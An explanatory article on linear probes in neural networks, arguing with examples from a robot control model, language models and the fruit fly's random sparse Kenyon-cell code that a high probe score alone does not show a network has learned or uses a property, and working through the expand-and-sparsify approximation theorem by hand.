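# Linear Probes on Random Sparse Codes: What Readability Shows About What a Network Represents

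## What a linear probe measures and what people conclude from it

A linear probe is a simple statistical model that predicts a property of an input from the internal activity of a neural network. Machine-learning researchers fit linear probes to learn what information a network holds at each stage of its computation. Neuroscientists fit the same kind of model to brain recordings and call this decoding. When a probe predicts a property well, people often conclude that the network represents that property. For example, they conclude that a language model represents whether a sentence is true, or that a game-playing model represents the board.

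A random sparse code mixes an input through random, untrained weights into a much longer list of numbers and keeps only the few largest. If the list is long enough, a linear probe can predict from it any property that varies smoothly with the input. A good probe score can therefore come from a system that has learned nothing about the property, so anyone who runs a probe, or judges a paper that relies on one, needs further evidence before concluding that a network has learned it.

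### A probe on a robot's control model

A neural network computes in steps, called layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies some simple nonlinear function and hands a new list to the next layer. The numbers in the list are the layer's activations. Written as a vector z, they are all that a linear probe has to go on, and its prediction is

w · z + b

with one weight in w for each activation, and a constant b. To fit the probe, a researcher collects inputs for which the property is already known, runs them through the network with the network's own weights frozen, and picks the w and b that predict the known values best. The score comes from further inputs that played no part in the fitting. If the property is a category, such as noun or verb, the probe computes one sum per category and the largest wins. Any weighted sum of activations is a readout,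 whether a researcher fits it or the next layer computes it.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, probed π0.5, a model that takes camera images, readings of a robot's own position and a written instruction, and outputs arm movements. Their version had been trained further on ten manipulation tasks, with 500 recorded demonstrations of each. The probes predicted task progress, measured as the fraction of the demonstration still to run. This label needs no human labeller, since at step t of a T-step demonstration it is 1 − t/T. They stored the activations at every step, averaged them over the tokens (the pieces the model cuts images and text into) and fitted one probe per layer. At the first layer of the model's language backbone, the probe reached an R² of 0.95 on held-out data.

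R² is the share of the label's variance that the probe predicts. The labels run evenly from 1 to 0, so their standard deviation is about 0.29. A probe with an R² of 0.95 is therefore typically off by about 0.065, or six to seven seconds in a 100-second demonstration.

The fit is impressive but easy to overinterpret. Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the target noun in the instruction, from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate", without changing the images. The robot in the images was still moving the pear, so its progress on the new task was zero, but the probe's output hardly changed. The probe was probably using only the images. A second probe, at a deeper layer, did respond to the swap after the researchers added swapped instructions to its training data and labelled them as zero progress, but its R² on ordinary demonstrations was only 0.33.

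### The linear representation hypothesis

One reason to keep a probe this simple is that a more powerful one could learn to compute the property on its own. The other is the linear representation hypothesis. In its popular form, which comes from Elhage and colleagues (2022), it holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature here is any concept or relation that researchers look for, and a direction is a vector like w. The further the activations lie along that vector, the more of the feature is present. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in two papers from 2022 and in 447 from 2025.

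The survey separates three versions of the claim that networks represent features as linear directions. In the strong version, every feature a network uses lies along a linear direction. Counterexamples exist, since language models place the days of the week on a circle and one type of recurrent network stores a token's position in concentric shells. In the weak version, the one most papers use, some features lie along linear directions. This version is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a nonlinear feature doesn't contradict it.

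The causal version of the linear representation hypothesis, from Park and colleagues, starts from pairs of words that differ in a single concept, such as king and queen. Under this version, the difference between the two words' vectors lies in the same subspace for every pair that varies the same concept, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding the difference vector to the activations changes it. Park and colleagues showed how these three claims are connected under a suitable inner product, but only for a network's last layer. Experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has a good explanation of why.

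Lee and colleagues propose replacing the slogan with a falsifiable claim about a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. The claim is true if some W and b keep the expected loss of the linear probe Wz + b on that dataset within a stated tolerance. They call this representation formation. Representation use is a separate claim, which requires that a specified change to the activations produce the matching change in the model's output.

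A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of feature. In a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a stone is black or white were right 62–75% of the time, while probes for whether the stone belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The two labels differ only by whose turn it is, but converting one into the other means reversing the answer on alternate turns, which a single weighted sum cannot do.

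### Four claims behind one score

People use a probe's score to support claims of very different strength. Four of them matter here:

1. The property is decodable, meaning that a readout predicts it from the activations. A held-out score well above guessing is enough.
2. Training made it decodable. This takes an untrained control, the same probe on the same network with random weights. Without one there is no telling what training contributed.
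3. The property organises the activations: it accounts for much of the way they vary. The evidence has to run in the other direction, from the property to the activations, or come from the distances between activation vectors.
4. The network uses the information when it computes its output. Somebody has to remove or alter what the probe reads and watch what the output does.

The word "represents" can mean any of these, so it says little unless the writer specifies which. The claims are listed roughly in order of how much work it takes to gather evidence for them, and a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. For example, a network can use information from an untrained layer if the layers after it have learned to extract that information.

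Organisation is perhaps the easiest of the four to overlook. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) shows several arrangements in which a straight boundary separates two categories of objects. In one, the categories form two distinct clusters, while in another, all the objects form a single cloud and the boundary passes through it. A linear probe can score perfectly on both, even though the category accounts for little of the variation in the activations in the second.

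Descriptions of probe results often claim more than the probe measured. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) gives the usual conclusion from a good score as "the model has learned information relevant for the property", and the word "learned" already credits training. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a bolder inference, from where probes succeed to how the model computes. Researchers fitted probes to successive layers of the language model BERT and found that surface properties of the text became predictable first, then grammar, then meaning. They argued that BERT processes language in the order of a classical text-processing pipeline.

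Models do not always use the information that probes can decode from them. One reason, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that a layer can hold information left over from earlier processing that later computation never uses. Elazar and colleagues removed the information that probes had found and measured how the model's behaviour changed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts their finding that a probe's score need not reflect how much the information mattered for the task. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports linear readouts of a concept's parent category in four models, with accuracies from about 0.5 to 0.9. The directions behind these readouts varied widely in how much they influenced the words the models predicted. In Qwen3 14B in particular, the readouts were often reasonably accurate even though the directions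 had little causal effect.

The robot model is another such case. Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted the first-layer activations along the line of w to imitate a later moment, when the fraction of the task remaining is 0.2 lower. Probes at the later layers showed no change, and the model's actions did not become more like those at the later moment. The researchers concluded that task progress is not steerable. The model may still use progress in some form that this direction misses, but the probe result is not evidence that it does.

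A probe used as a monitor only has to predict well on the inputs it will receive, so its operator doesn't need to know whether training produced the signal or whether the network relies on it. For example, a probe on the same first layer can be used to detect a stuck robot. If a task usually takes a known number of steps, the number taken so far gives the fraction of the task expected to remain. When the probe's reading exceeds that fraction by more than a set threshold, the robot is probably stuck. This detector needs no examples of failure, and it was competitive with detectors trained on labelled failures.

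A monitor needs a correlation that persists when the inputs change. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes probes that sorted true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy on data without negations. When the test included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%, even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. Those probes would also have failed as lie detectors, regardless of what a representation of truth requires.

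### Is available information already a representation?

Some researchers make a serious argument that linear decodability is itself a kind of representation. The cells of the retina already carry all the information about a scene that the rest of the visual system can act on. Later brain areas cannot add to this information, but they can rearrange it so that a downstream neuron, which roughly computes a weighted sum of its inputs, can identify an object in a single step. The linear probe stands in for that neuron. Kriegeskorte and Kievit accordingly call information explicit when it can be read out linearly.

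The same reasoning applies to language models. A layer's activations are a function of the input, so they cannot contain more information about the input's grammar than the input does. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, they contain exactly as much. If a probe measured the total amount of information, we would therefore learn nothing about the network from it.

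Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied a quantity that fits better. Let V be the family of predictors that some observer is able to compute. Let H_V(Y | Z) be the lowest average loss, in negative log-probability, that a member of V can reach in predicting Y from Z, and H_V(Y) the lowest it can reach without Z. The usable information from Z to Y is the difference:

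I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is the same as the mutual information of classical information theory, which no computation can increase. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information. For example, an intercepted, encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans but almost no usable information for a reader without the key. Decrypting the message makes the information usable to that reader.

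A linear probe is the case in which V holds only weighted sums. Suppose each predictor returns a normal distribution with mean w · z + b and variance fixed at ½. The negative log-probability of y is then the squared error plus a constant. The best average without Z is the variance of Y plus that constant, and using Z reduces it to the variance left over after the linear fit plus the same constant. The difference is R² times the variance of Y. So the 0.95 from the robot model measures usable information for an observer who can only take weighted sums. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to what a layer offers beyond some baseline. With word identity as the baseline, part of speech turned out to be accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested.

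Most philosophers have asked for more than decodability. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing something is a matter of carrying information about it, then probes bear directly on what a model represents. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue against what they call the decoder's dictum, which holds that if information can be decoded from neural activity, that is strong evidence about what the activity represents. By a representation they mean an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because it carries that information. Neuroscientists already distrust nonlinear classifiers, which can extract information that the brain could never use. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" as well, because they use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain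 uses it.

Their best example is visual motion. Most cells in the brain area MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex, V1. Yet in one brain-imaging study, a classifier decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from MT+. Some of that mismatch arises because a single brain-imaging measurement averages over a great many cells. A researcher can record every activation in an artificial network exactly, which removes that part of the problem. But the fitting procedure may still produce a w that resembles nothing the next layer computes.

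*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) makes the most detailed proposal for language models. It holds that activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can in principle misrepresent the property. A successful probe shows only that the first criterion is met. To test the second, one alters the activations so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain while probes for other properties keep their predictions, and then checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, if a model uses the subject's number to continue "the man with the children", altering the activations for number should make it less certain whether to continue with "is" or "are". A switch from "is" to "was" would also make the output worse, but it would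 not be evidence that the model uses number.

The opposite operation tests for misrepresentation. Suppose a model wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and we suspect that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, correcting the part of speech in the activations should make the model accept the sentence.

Not everyone on this side requires all three criteria. Herrmann and Levinstein, who focus on belief, require accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subject matter, and use. They consider a separate misrepresentation test redundant, since a model that represents truth can always label a given claim incorrectly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops the misrepresentation criterion. They all keep the use criterion, which distinguishes their accounts from the neuroscientists' definition. Kriegeskorte and Kievit require only that a downstream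 neuron *could* read the information, while Harding requires that some later part of the system actually does.

Random codes make it unclear what a successful probe shows about representation, whether representation means linear availability alone or also requires that the model use the information. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) notes that almost any smooth target can be decoded from wide random features, so a probe alone cannot distinguish them from activations that the property really organises. If linear availability is enough, a random code represents almost every smooth property of its input at once. This position is consistent, since the information is there for whatever reads the code, but saying that the code represents a property then doesn't distinguish that property from other smooth ones. Requiring use as well puts the definition in a better position,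 but a random code meets the information requirement before anyone runs a probe, so the whole case for representation has to rest on interventions. Even the careful definition of representation formation in the 2026 survey doesn't require the model to be trained, so a random code can satisfy that too.

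## The fly's random sparse code and the theorem about it

The part of the fruit fly's brain that handles smell has a random code of this kind. The fly uses it to tell odours apart and to remember which came with sugar and which with an electric shock. The circuit can be modelled in two lines of algebra. Dasgupta and Tosh (2020), in *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations*, proved that weighted sums of the model's output can approximate any smooth function of its input.

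### Fifty inputs, two thousand Kenyon cells, a hundred winners

A fly has roughly 2,500 odour receptor neurons of about 50 types. Each type responds to a different range of chemicals, and all neurons of one type send their signals to the same relay point, so an odour reaches the brain as a list of about 50 firing rates. The circuit first rescales this list so that the average rate is about the same for every odour at every concentration. According to *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem* (Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha, 2017), this rescaling keeps the fly from confusing an odour's strength with its identity.

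The 50 rates then pass to about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell adds up the rates of about six of the 50 types, chosen more or less at random. All the Kenyon cells excite a single large neuron, the anterior paired lateral neuron (APL), which inhibits them in return, so only the 5% with the strongest input keep firing. In *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies*, Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha (2021) describe this as mapping an odour from a point in 50 dimensions to a point in 2,000 dimensions, with about 100 coordinates above zero. Output neurons read this pattern, and the fly learns mainly by changing the strength of the Kenyon cells' connections to them.

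These are round numbers. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* reports about 2,600 Kenyon cells on each side of one fly's brain and 1,917 on one side of another's. The share of active cells seems to vary less. *Induction of aversive learning through thermogenetic activation of Kenyon cell ensembles* puts it at about 5%, regardless of the odour's concentration or chemical complexity. One reason may be that the APL neuron matches its inhibition to the strength of the incoming signal, as *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity* reports.

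The wiring is less random than people once thought. Caron and colleagues traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells and found no two with the same combination. Cheng, Charng and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila*, compared a nearly complete wiring diagram of 1,745 Kenyon cells with shuffled versions of it. They found that one class of Kenyon cells favours the input types that respond to food odours, while another class draws on all types and receives most of the output of some of them, including several that respond to pheromones. When the researchers reduced their data to the size of the earlier sample, the wiring looked random.

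Competition between Kenyon cells is also less uniform than a single top-5% rule implies. *Localized inhibition in the Drosophila mushroom body* reports that the APL neuron inhibits nearby Kenyon cells more than distant ones. The mathematical models leave out both complications, since their wiring is fully random and all their units take part in one competition.

### The 2017 model: similar odours get similar tags

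Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha noticed that the circuit resembles locality-sensitive hashing, a method for searching large collections. The method gives every image in a collection a short tag, computed so that similar images tend to get similar tags. A search for the images most like a given one then compares only the tags. The usual version multiplies the input by a few random vectors and keeps all the results, while the fly's version uses many random vectors and keeps only the largest results.

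The researchers compared the fly's method with the usual one on sets of 10,000 items, scoring how well the items with the closest tags matched the items that were truly closest. With four nonzero values per tag, the fly's method scored 44.8% on images of handwritten digits, against 16.0% for the usual method. Much of the advantage depends on keeping the most active units. On another set of image data, tags made from the four most active units scored 32.4%, while tags made from four units picked at random and fixed in advance scored 17.7%.

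Dasgupta and colleagues also proved that the random wiring preserves distances on average. If two inputs have the same total activity, the expected squared distance between their 2,000 sums is proportional to the squared distance between the inputs. The proof covers the expansion but not the winner-take-all step. It concerns only similarity, so it doesn't show which properties of an odour a weighted sum of the tag could predict.

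### The expand-and-sparsify model

Dasgupta and Tosh took up that problem with a simpler model. The input x is a list of d numbers, scaled so that its length as a vector is 1. The expansion is a matrix Θ with m rows θ_1, …, θ_m. Each row is a random direction, drawn independently and uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions. The model computes the code z in two steps:

1. y = Θx, so that y_j = θ_j · x.
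2. z_j = 1 if y_j is one of the k largest entries of y, and z_j = 0 otherwise.

The second step is the k-winner-take-all rule, and z is the expand-and-sparsify code. The fly's numbers would be d = 50, m = 2,000 and k = 100. The 2017 model mostly kept the winners' firing rates, whereas this one records only which units won. This simplification is reasonable for the fly because Kenyon cells tend to fire no spikes or just a few for a given odour, according to *A neural theory for counting memories*.

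The code loses the length of the input. Multiplying x by a positive number c multiplies every y_j by c, so the ranking doesn't change and the same k units have the highest values. Since x and cx have the same code, no readout can distinguish them. A probe could not recover an odour's concentration from z if concentration affected only the length of x. This is why Dasgupta and Tosh can restrict the inputs to length 1 without losing any information the code would have kept.

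In Dasgupta and Tosh's model, each θ_j has a positive or negative weight for all d inputs, but a Kenyon cell in the fly adds up only about six. They list expansions with only a few inputs per unit as an open problem, so their theorem does not strictly cover the fly circuit that inspired it.

### A readout made of averages

Since x and θ_j both have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2y_j. A larger y_j means a smaller distance, so the k winning units are those whose θ's lie closest to x. Each unit therefore responds only to inputs in its own neighbourhood. The set of inputs that make unit j fire is its cell, C_j (a region of the sphere, not a biological cell). The cells overlap, and every input belongs to exactly k of them.

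Now let f be the property we want to predict, with a value f(x) for every input. Dasgupta and Tosh use this readout:

f̂(x) = (1/k) Σ_j w_j z_j, where w_j = E[z_j f(x)] / P(z_j = 1)

The expectation E and the probability P are taken over the inputs. The weight w_j is the average of f over the cell C_j. (Dasgupta and Tosh call it the expected value of z_j f(x), but the division is needed to make that an average over C_j.) Exactly k of the z_j equal 1, so the prediction f̂(x) is the plain average of the weights of the k cells that contain x.

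These weights are easy to learn. Each time unit j fires, we move w_j slightly towards the current value of f, and over many inputs w_j settles near the average of f over the inputs that make j fire. This is a Hebbian rule, meaning that the change to a connection depends only on the activity at its two ends, so each weight is learned independently of the others.

A researcher who fits a linear probe by least squares will get different weights, because the fit adjusts them all together. But the averages are among the weights the fit could have chosen, so with unlimited data its mean squared error cannot be larger than theirs. If f̂ is never wrong by more than ε, the best linear probe therefore has

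R² ≥ 1 − ε² / Var(f)

For example, if a label were as spread out as the robot model's task progress and f̂ were within 0.065 of it on every input, a linear probe on the random code would be certain to reach about the same R² as the robot probe.

### The proof

The theorem needs f to be smooth in a specific sense. A function is λ-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ λ ‖x − x′‖

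λ caps how fast f can change as the input moves. With λ = 2, two inputs at distance 0.1 can differ in f by at most 0.2. A yes-or-no label jumps from 0 to 1 at the border between its classes, so no λ is large enough if inputs of both classes lie arbitrarily close to the border. If a gap of width g separates the classes, λ = 1/g is large enough.

**Lemma 1** bounds the error of the readout by the size of the cells. The diameter of a cell is the largest distance between two points in it. Take an input x and one of its cells C_j. Every other input in C_j lies within diam(C_j) of x, so its value of f differs from f(x) by at most λ · diam(C_j). The average over the cell then differs from f(x) by no more than that either. Since f̂(x) is the mean of k such averages,

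|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ (λ/k) Σ_{j: x ∈ C_j} diam(C_j)

The error is at most λ times the average diameter of the cells that contain x. This bound holds for any code in which every input switches on exactly k units, whether the code is random or learned, and it is useful whenever the cells are small.

**Lemma 2** shows that random directions make the cells small. Scatter m points at random over the sphere. A region that covers a fraction p of the surface will contain mp of them on average, but some regions will get fewer by bad luck. The proof uses an earlier result that limits the bad luck everywhere at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, every ball that covers at least the fraction

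p* = (2/m) · (k + c_o (d log m + log 1/δ))

of the sphere contains k or more of the θ's. Here δ is the failure probability we are willing to accept and c_o is a fixed constant. We would expect such a ball to contain more than 2k of the θ's, so there is a margin of safety. The term with the logarithms pays for making the claim about all balls together.

Next, we choose r large enough that a ball of radius r around any input covers at least a fraction p* of the sphere. Each such ball then contains at least k θ's, so every input's k nearest θ's are within distance r. Unit j can therefore fire only for inputs within r of θ_j, which means the cell C_j fits into a ball of radius r and has diameter at most 2r.

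**Theorem 3** combines the two lemmas. The surface of a sphere in d dimensions is itself (d − 1)-dimensional, so the fraction that a small ball covers grows as r^(d−1). Setting that fraction equal to p* and solving for r gives a radius proportional to p* to the power 1/(d − 1). Putting this into Lemma 1, we get, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of Θ and for every input x,

|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ c_d λ (2k/m + 2c_o(d log m + log 1/δ)/m)^(1/(d−1))

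where c_d depends only on d. If k is at least c_o(d log m + log 1/δ), the second term in the bracket is no larger than the first and the bound becomes

|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ c_d λ (4k/m)^(1/(d−1))

The condition on k only simplifies the formula. Asghari, Ram and Sinha (2026) point out in *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* that the longer version holds for any k.

A later paper filled in the constants. Sinha and Tosh (2026), in *Optimal rates for density and mode estimation with expand-and-sparsify representations*, showed that when k is large compared with d log m, each cell contains one ball around θ_j and fits inside another that is only slightly larger. Both balls cover close to k/m of the sphere. The diameter of every cell is then at most

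(4/√3) · (6√d · k/m)^(1/(d−1))

So the cells are nearly round patches of nearly equal area, and each unit in a random code detects inputs from one arbitrary patch of the input space.

### How the error falls with width

The bound shrinks only when the fraction of active units, k/m, shrinks. Widening the code while keeping 5% of its units active does not help, because each cell still covers about 5% of the sphere. Asghari and colleagues note that this limit applies to the averaging weights, and that fitted weights may approximate f better. This is plausible because a wide code has many overlapping cells, and a fitted readout can use the differences between them.

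Because of the exponent 1/(d − 1), the bound shrinks slowly as m/k grows when the input has many dimensions. Halving the bound requires multiplying m/k by 2^(d−1), which is 4 for d = 3, 512 for d = 10 and more than 500 trillion for d = 50. Dasgupta and Tosh's other theorems cover inputs that occupy only a low-dimensional part of the sphere, where changing the sparsification rule or the choice of θ's can avoid much of this increase in m/k.

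Theorem 3 also assumes that the averages w_j are known, but in practice we have to estimate them from a limited number of labelled examples. If n examples are spread evenly over the sphere, each unit fires on about nk/m of them. With 10,000 examples, each weight is an average over about 500 examples if 5% of units are active, but only about 10 if 0.1% are. Sparser codes therefore make the weights noisier, even though they blur f less.

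Asghari and colleagues proved a bound for classifiers trained on the code, with one term for the blur and another for the noise. The blur term depends mainly on k/m, as in Theorem 3. If we allow weights as large as the averaging readout may need, the noise term depends on nk/m, the number of examples per unit. A low probe score on a random code can therefore mean that the probe had too few examples, even when a good readout exists.

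In some problems, the values of f are unavailable. In density estimation, for example, the task is to estimate how common inputs near x are from a sample of inputs alone. Sinha and Tosh observed that Theorem 3 guarantees a good readout if the density is smooth, but gives no way to find it, because the density is unknown. They therefore set each weight in proportion to how often its unit fires on the sample. If m grows in proportion to the sample size and k is chosen suitably, the error of this readout shrinks as fast as that of any possible method, up to a constant factor.

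### Nearest neighbours without training points

The readout f̂ works much like nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts f(x) by averaging the labels of the k training examples closest to x. The readout averages the weights of the k θ's closest to x instead. Dasgupta and Tosh call the θ's surrogate training points. Each is a random location that gets its label, w_j, from the real inputs around it.

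The usual theory of nearest neighbours assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the test inputs, whereas the θ's need not have anything to do with the data. They cover the whole sphere, so there will be enough of them near any input if m is large enough. The code supplies a fine set of locations that is the same for every f, and everything specific to f is in the weights learned from the labels.

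The classical universal approximation theorems, proved from 1989 onwards, show that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough and the weights into it are chosen to suit the function. In Theorem 3, by contrast, these weights are random and fixed, and only the readout changes from one function to the next. The hidden layer can also be as sparse as one likes, and the theorem gives an explicit bound on how wide it has to be.

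### One random draw serves every smooth function

The order of the choices in Theorem 3 matters for anyone who wants to draw conclusions from a probe. Written out in full, it is:

- fix d, k, m, λ and a failure probability δ, and draw Θ at random;
- with probability at least 1 − δ, the draw is a good one, and then
- for every λ-Lipschitz function f there are weights w such that
- the readout is within the stated error of f(x) for every input x.

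Dasgupta and Tosh state the theorem for a single function f, but their proof gives this stronger version. The proof uses the randomness of Θ only in Lemma 2, which concerns the sizes of the cells and does not involve f. If the cells are small, the guarantee therefore holds for every f at once, and a researcher can draw Θ before choosing a property. The inputs can also follow any distribution on the sphere, although the weights depend on the distribution.

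The bound applies to every λ-Lipschitz function, which is a very large class. It may include the pleasantness of an odour, if similar odours are similarly pleasant. It also includes the distance from x to a point chosen at random, which is Lipschitz with λ = 1. The bound for this useless function is the same as for any meaningful one with the same λ.

The theorem depends on f only through its λ and its averages over the cells. It does not require that f be a concept, that the expansion be trained for a goal, or that any later stage use the readout. In the fly, output neurons do read the Kenyon cells, but the theorem would hold even if nothing did.

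## A readout worked out by hand

On a circle the input has only two dimensions, so every cell is an arc and we can work out a readout on paper. We calculated the numbers in this example for this reference, and they do not come from a published experiment. An input is x = (cos θ, sin θ), with all angles θ equally likely. The m directions have equally spaced angles θ_j to keep the arithmetic short, whereas in Theorem 3 they are random. Two units are active at a time, so k = 2.

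### Eight units and a cosine

With m = 8, the directions lie at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on. An input at 60° is closest to the directions at 45° and 90°, so those two units fire. Each unit fires for all inputs within 45° of its own direction, so its cell is an arc 90° wide that overlaps its neighbours' cells.

Suppose we want to predict cos θ, the input's horizontal coordinate. The weight of unit j is the average of cos θ over its cell:

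w_j = (sin h / h) · cos θ_j ≈ 0.90 cos θ_j

where h = π/4 is half the width of the cell in radians. The table lists these weights, along with those for two other targets discussed below.

| Direction | Cell | Weight for cos θ | Weight for sin 3θ | Weight for the sign of x₁·x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −45° to 45° | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 0° to 90° | 0.64 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 90° | 45° to 135° | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
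| 135° | 90° to 180° | −0.64 | 0.21 | −1 |
| 180° | 135° to 225° | −0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 225° | 180° to 270° | −0.64 | −0.21 | 1 |
| 270° | 225° to 315° | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 315° | 270° to 360° | 0.64 | −0.21 | −1 |

For the input at 60°, the readout averages 0.64 and 0 and predicts 0.32, while the true cosine is 0.5. It predicts 0.32 for every other input between 45° and 90° because they all switch on the same two units. The cosine falls from 0.71 to 0 across that arc, so the error is largest just past 45°, at about 0.39. This is well below Lemma 1's bound of 1.41, the straight-line distance between the two ends of a cell.

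Different weights would not help much. The code takes only eight values, one for each 45° arc between neighbouring directions, so any readout predicts a single number per arc. Where the quantity being predicted runs from 0.71 to 0 across an arc, that number must be off by at least 0.35 somewhere. Sinha (2024), in *Non-parametric classification via expand-and-sparsify representation*, proved more generally that the overlaps of the cells divide the input space into separate pieces, and that all inputs in a piece have the same code.

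With m = 64, the arcs are 5.6° wide and the worst error falls to about 0.05, so using eight times as many units cuts the error to about an eighth. Theorem 3 gives the same rate, since for d = 2 its exponent 1/(d − 1) equals 1 and the bound is proportional to k/m. Random directions would do somewhat worse because they leave uneven gaps. The largest gap between 64 random directions averages about 27°, and the logarithm in the theorem's longer bound accounts for these larger gaps.

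### A second target from the same units

The next function, sin 3θ, rises and falls three times around the circle. The directions and cells stay the same, and only the weights change.

With eight units, the averaging readout fails for sin 3θ. Each cell spans three quarters of a full oscillation, so positive and negative values mostly cancel in the average. The predictions never exceed 0.11 in absolute value, and the worst error is about 0.96, at 90°, where the target is −1 and the prediction is −0.04. With 64 units, the worst error is about 0.15, three times the error for the cosine. We would expect this from Lemma 1, since sin 3θ can change three times as fast as the cosine.

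A probe fitted by least squares does better on average. With eight units, its R² for sin 3θ is 0.61, compared with 0.17 for the averaging weights, because the fit makes the weights nearly seven times larger to compensate for the cancellation. Asghari and colleagues thought fitted weights might bring this kind of gain. For the cosine, R² rises only from 0.93 to 0.95. No choice of weights can follow sin 3θ as it swings from 0.71 to −1 inside one arc, so the worst error for that target stays above 0.85. With 64 units, both kinds of weights reach an R² of at least 0.99 on both targets.

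The R² of 0.99 for sin 3θ comes from 64 evenly spaced directions that have nothing to do with the target. A researcher who found the same R² in a network's activations therefore could not conclude from that score alone that the network had learned about threefold symmetry. The score also doesn't measure how much of the code's variation the target accounts for. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* uses the reverse R² to measure that.

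### The exclusive-or label

The exclusive-or of two conditions is true when exactly one of them holds. It is the standard example of a label that no weighted sum of the two conditions can compute. On the circle, we can use the sign of x₁·x₂, which is −1 when exactly one coordinate is positive and +1 when the coordinates have the same sign, so it alternates from one quadrant to the next.

Least squares and logistic regression both give a linear probe on x zero weights, and R² is zero. The product x₁·x₂, which equals ½ sin 2θ, and its sign are both uncorrelated with cos θ, sin θ and any weighted sum of them. This is because opposite points x and −x have the same label, but w · x has opposite signs at the two points, so any agreement at one is cancelled at the other. A line chosen by hand, x₁ + x₂ = 1, cuts off a single quadrant and classifies 75% of inputs correctly, which is the most any straight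 line can achieve.

The last column of the table gives the weights for the 8-unit code. The units at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315° each have a whole quadrant as their cell, so their weights are +1 or −1. The other four units have cells that straddle an axis, where the label averages to zero, so their weights are 0. For an input at 60°, the readout predicts (1 + 0)/2 = ½, and at 120° it predicts −½. The sign is correct for every input not on an axis. A least-squares fit doubles the weights and matches the label exactly (R² = 1).

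This perfect score depends on the axes falling on the borders between arcs. If we rotate all eight directions by 22.5°, half of the arcs have an axis through the middle. Any readout must get half of each of these arcs wrong, so accuracy falls to 75%, no better than the hand-picked line. With 64 units, even the worst rotation leaves about 97% correct, because only four thin arcs contain an axis.

The guarantees don't cover this label. Theorem 3 requires a Lipschitz function, and this label jumps at the axes. The bound of Asghari and colleagues for classifiers requires the log-odds of the label to be Lipschitz, which rules out any region where the label is certain. Still, the jumps reduce a probe's accuracy only near the axes, so its average accuracy can be very high.

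The exclusive-or is no harder to read from this code than either coordinate's sign. Weights of 2 on the units at 45° and 135° and −2 on the units at 225° and 315° give the sign of x₂. Changing which two units get the negative weights gives the sign of x₁ or the exclusive-or. All three readouts use weights of the same size, so a penalty on large weights doesn't favor either sign over the exclusive-or.

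*Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses Marks's observation that linear probes can often read the exclusive-or of two features from trained models. Marks argued that this should make probes generalise badly. If the second feature is always absent from the training data, the first feature and the exclusive-or fit the labels equally well, but they give opposite answers once the second feature appears. In the paper's toy network, reading a single feature requires a largest weight of 4, while reading the exclusive-or requires one of about 13. The usual penalty on large weights would therefore favour the single feature, which may partly explain why probes generalise as well as they do.

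### Linear in the code, nonlinear in the input

A linear probe on the code z succeeded at the exclusive-or because its output, w · z + b, is linear in z but z is a nonlinear function of x. On the circle, the probe's prediction is a staircase function of the angle, with one step per arc.

Sinha showed that when this function's weights are averages over a set of labelled examples, its prediction for x is a weighted average of the examples' labels. Examples that share more active units with x count for more. Suppose the examples are spread evenly and x lies at 20°. Examples between 0° and 45° share both of x's active units and contribute half of the prediction. The arcs on either side share one unit with x and contribute a quarter each. All other examples contribute nothing. For the exclusive-or label, the two upper arcs have the label +1 and the lower one has −1, so the prediction is ½ + ¼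 − ¼ = ½, as before.

This is a local-averaging method, in the same family as nearest neighbours. Sinha also compares it to a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, with each active cell corresponding to a leaf that x falls into. Sinha proves that as the number of examples grows, the method's error rate approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve, for any distribution of inputs and labels on the sphere. This requires k/m to shrink towards zero and the number of examples to grow faster than m·k. A linear classifier on x has no such guarantee, because it cannot compute exclusive-or.

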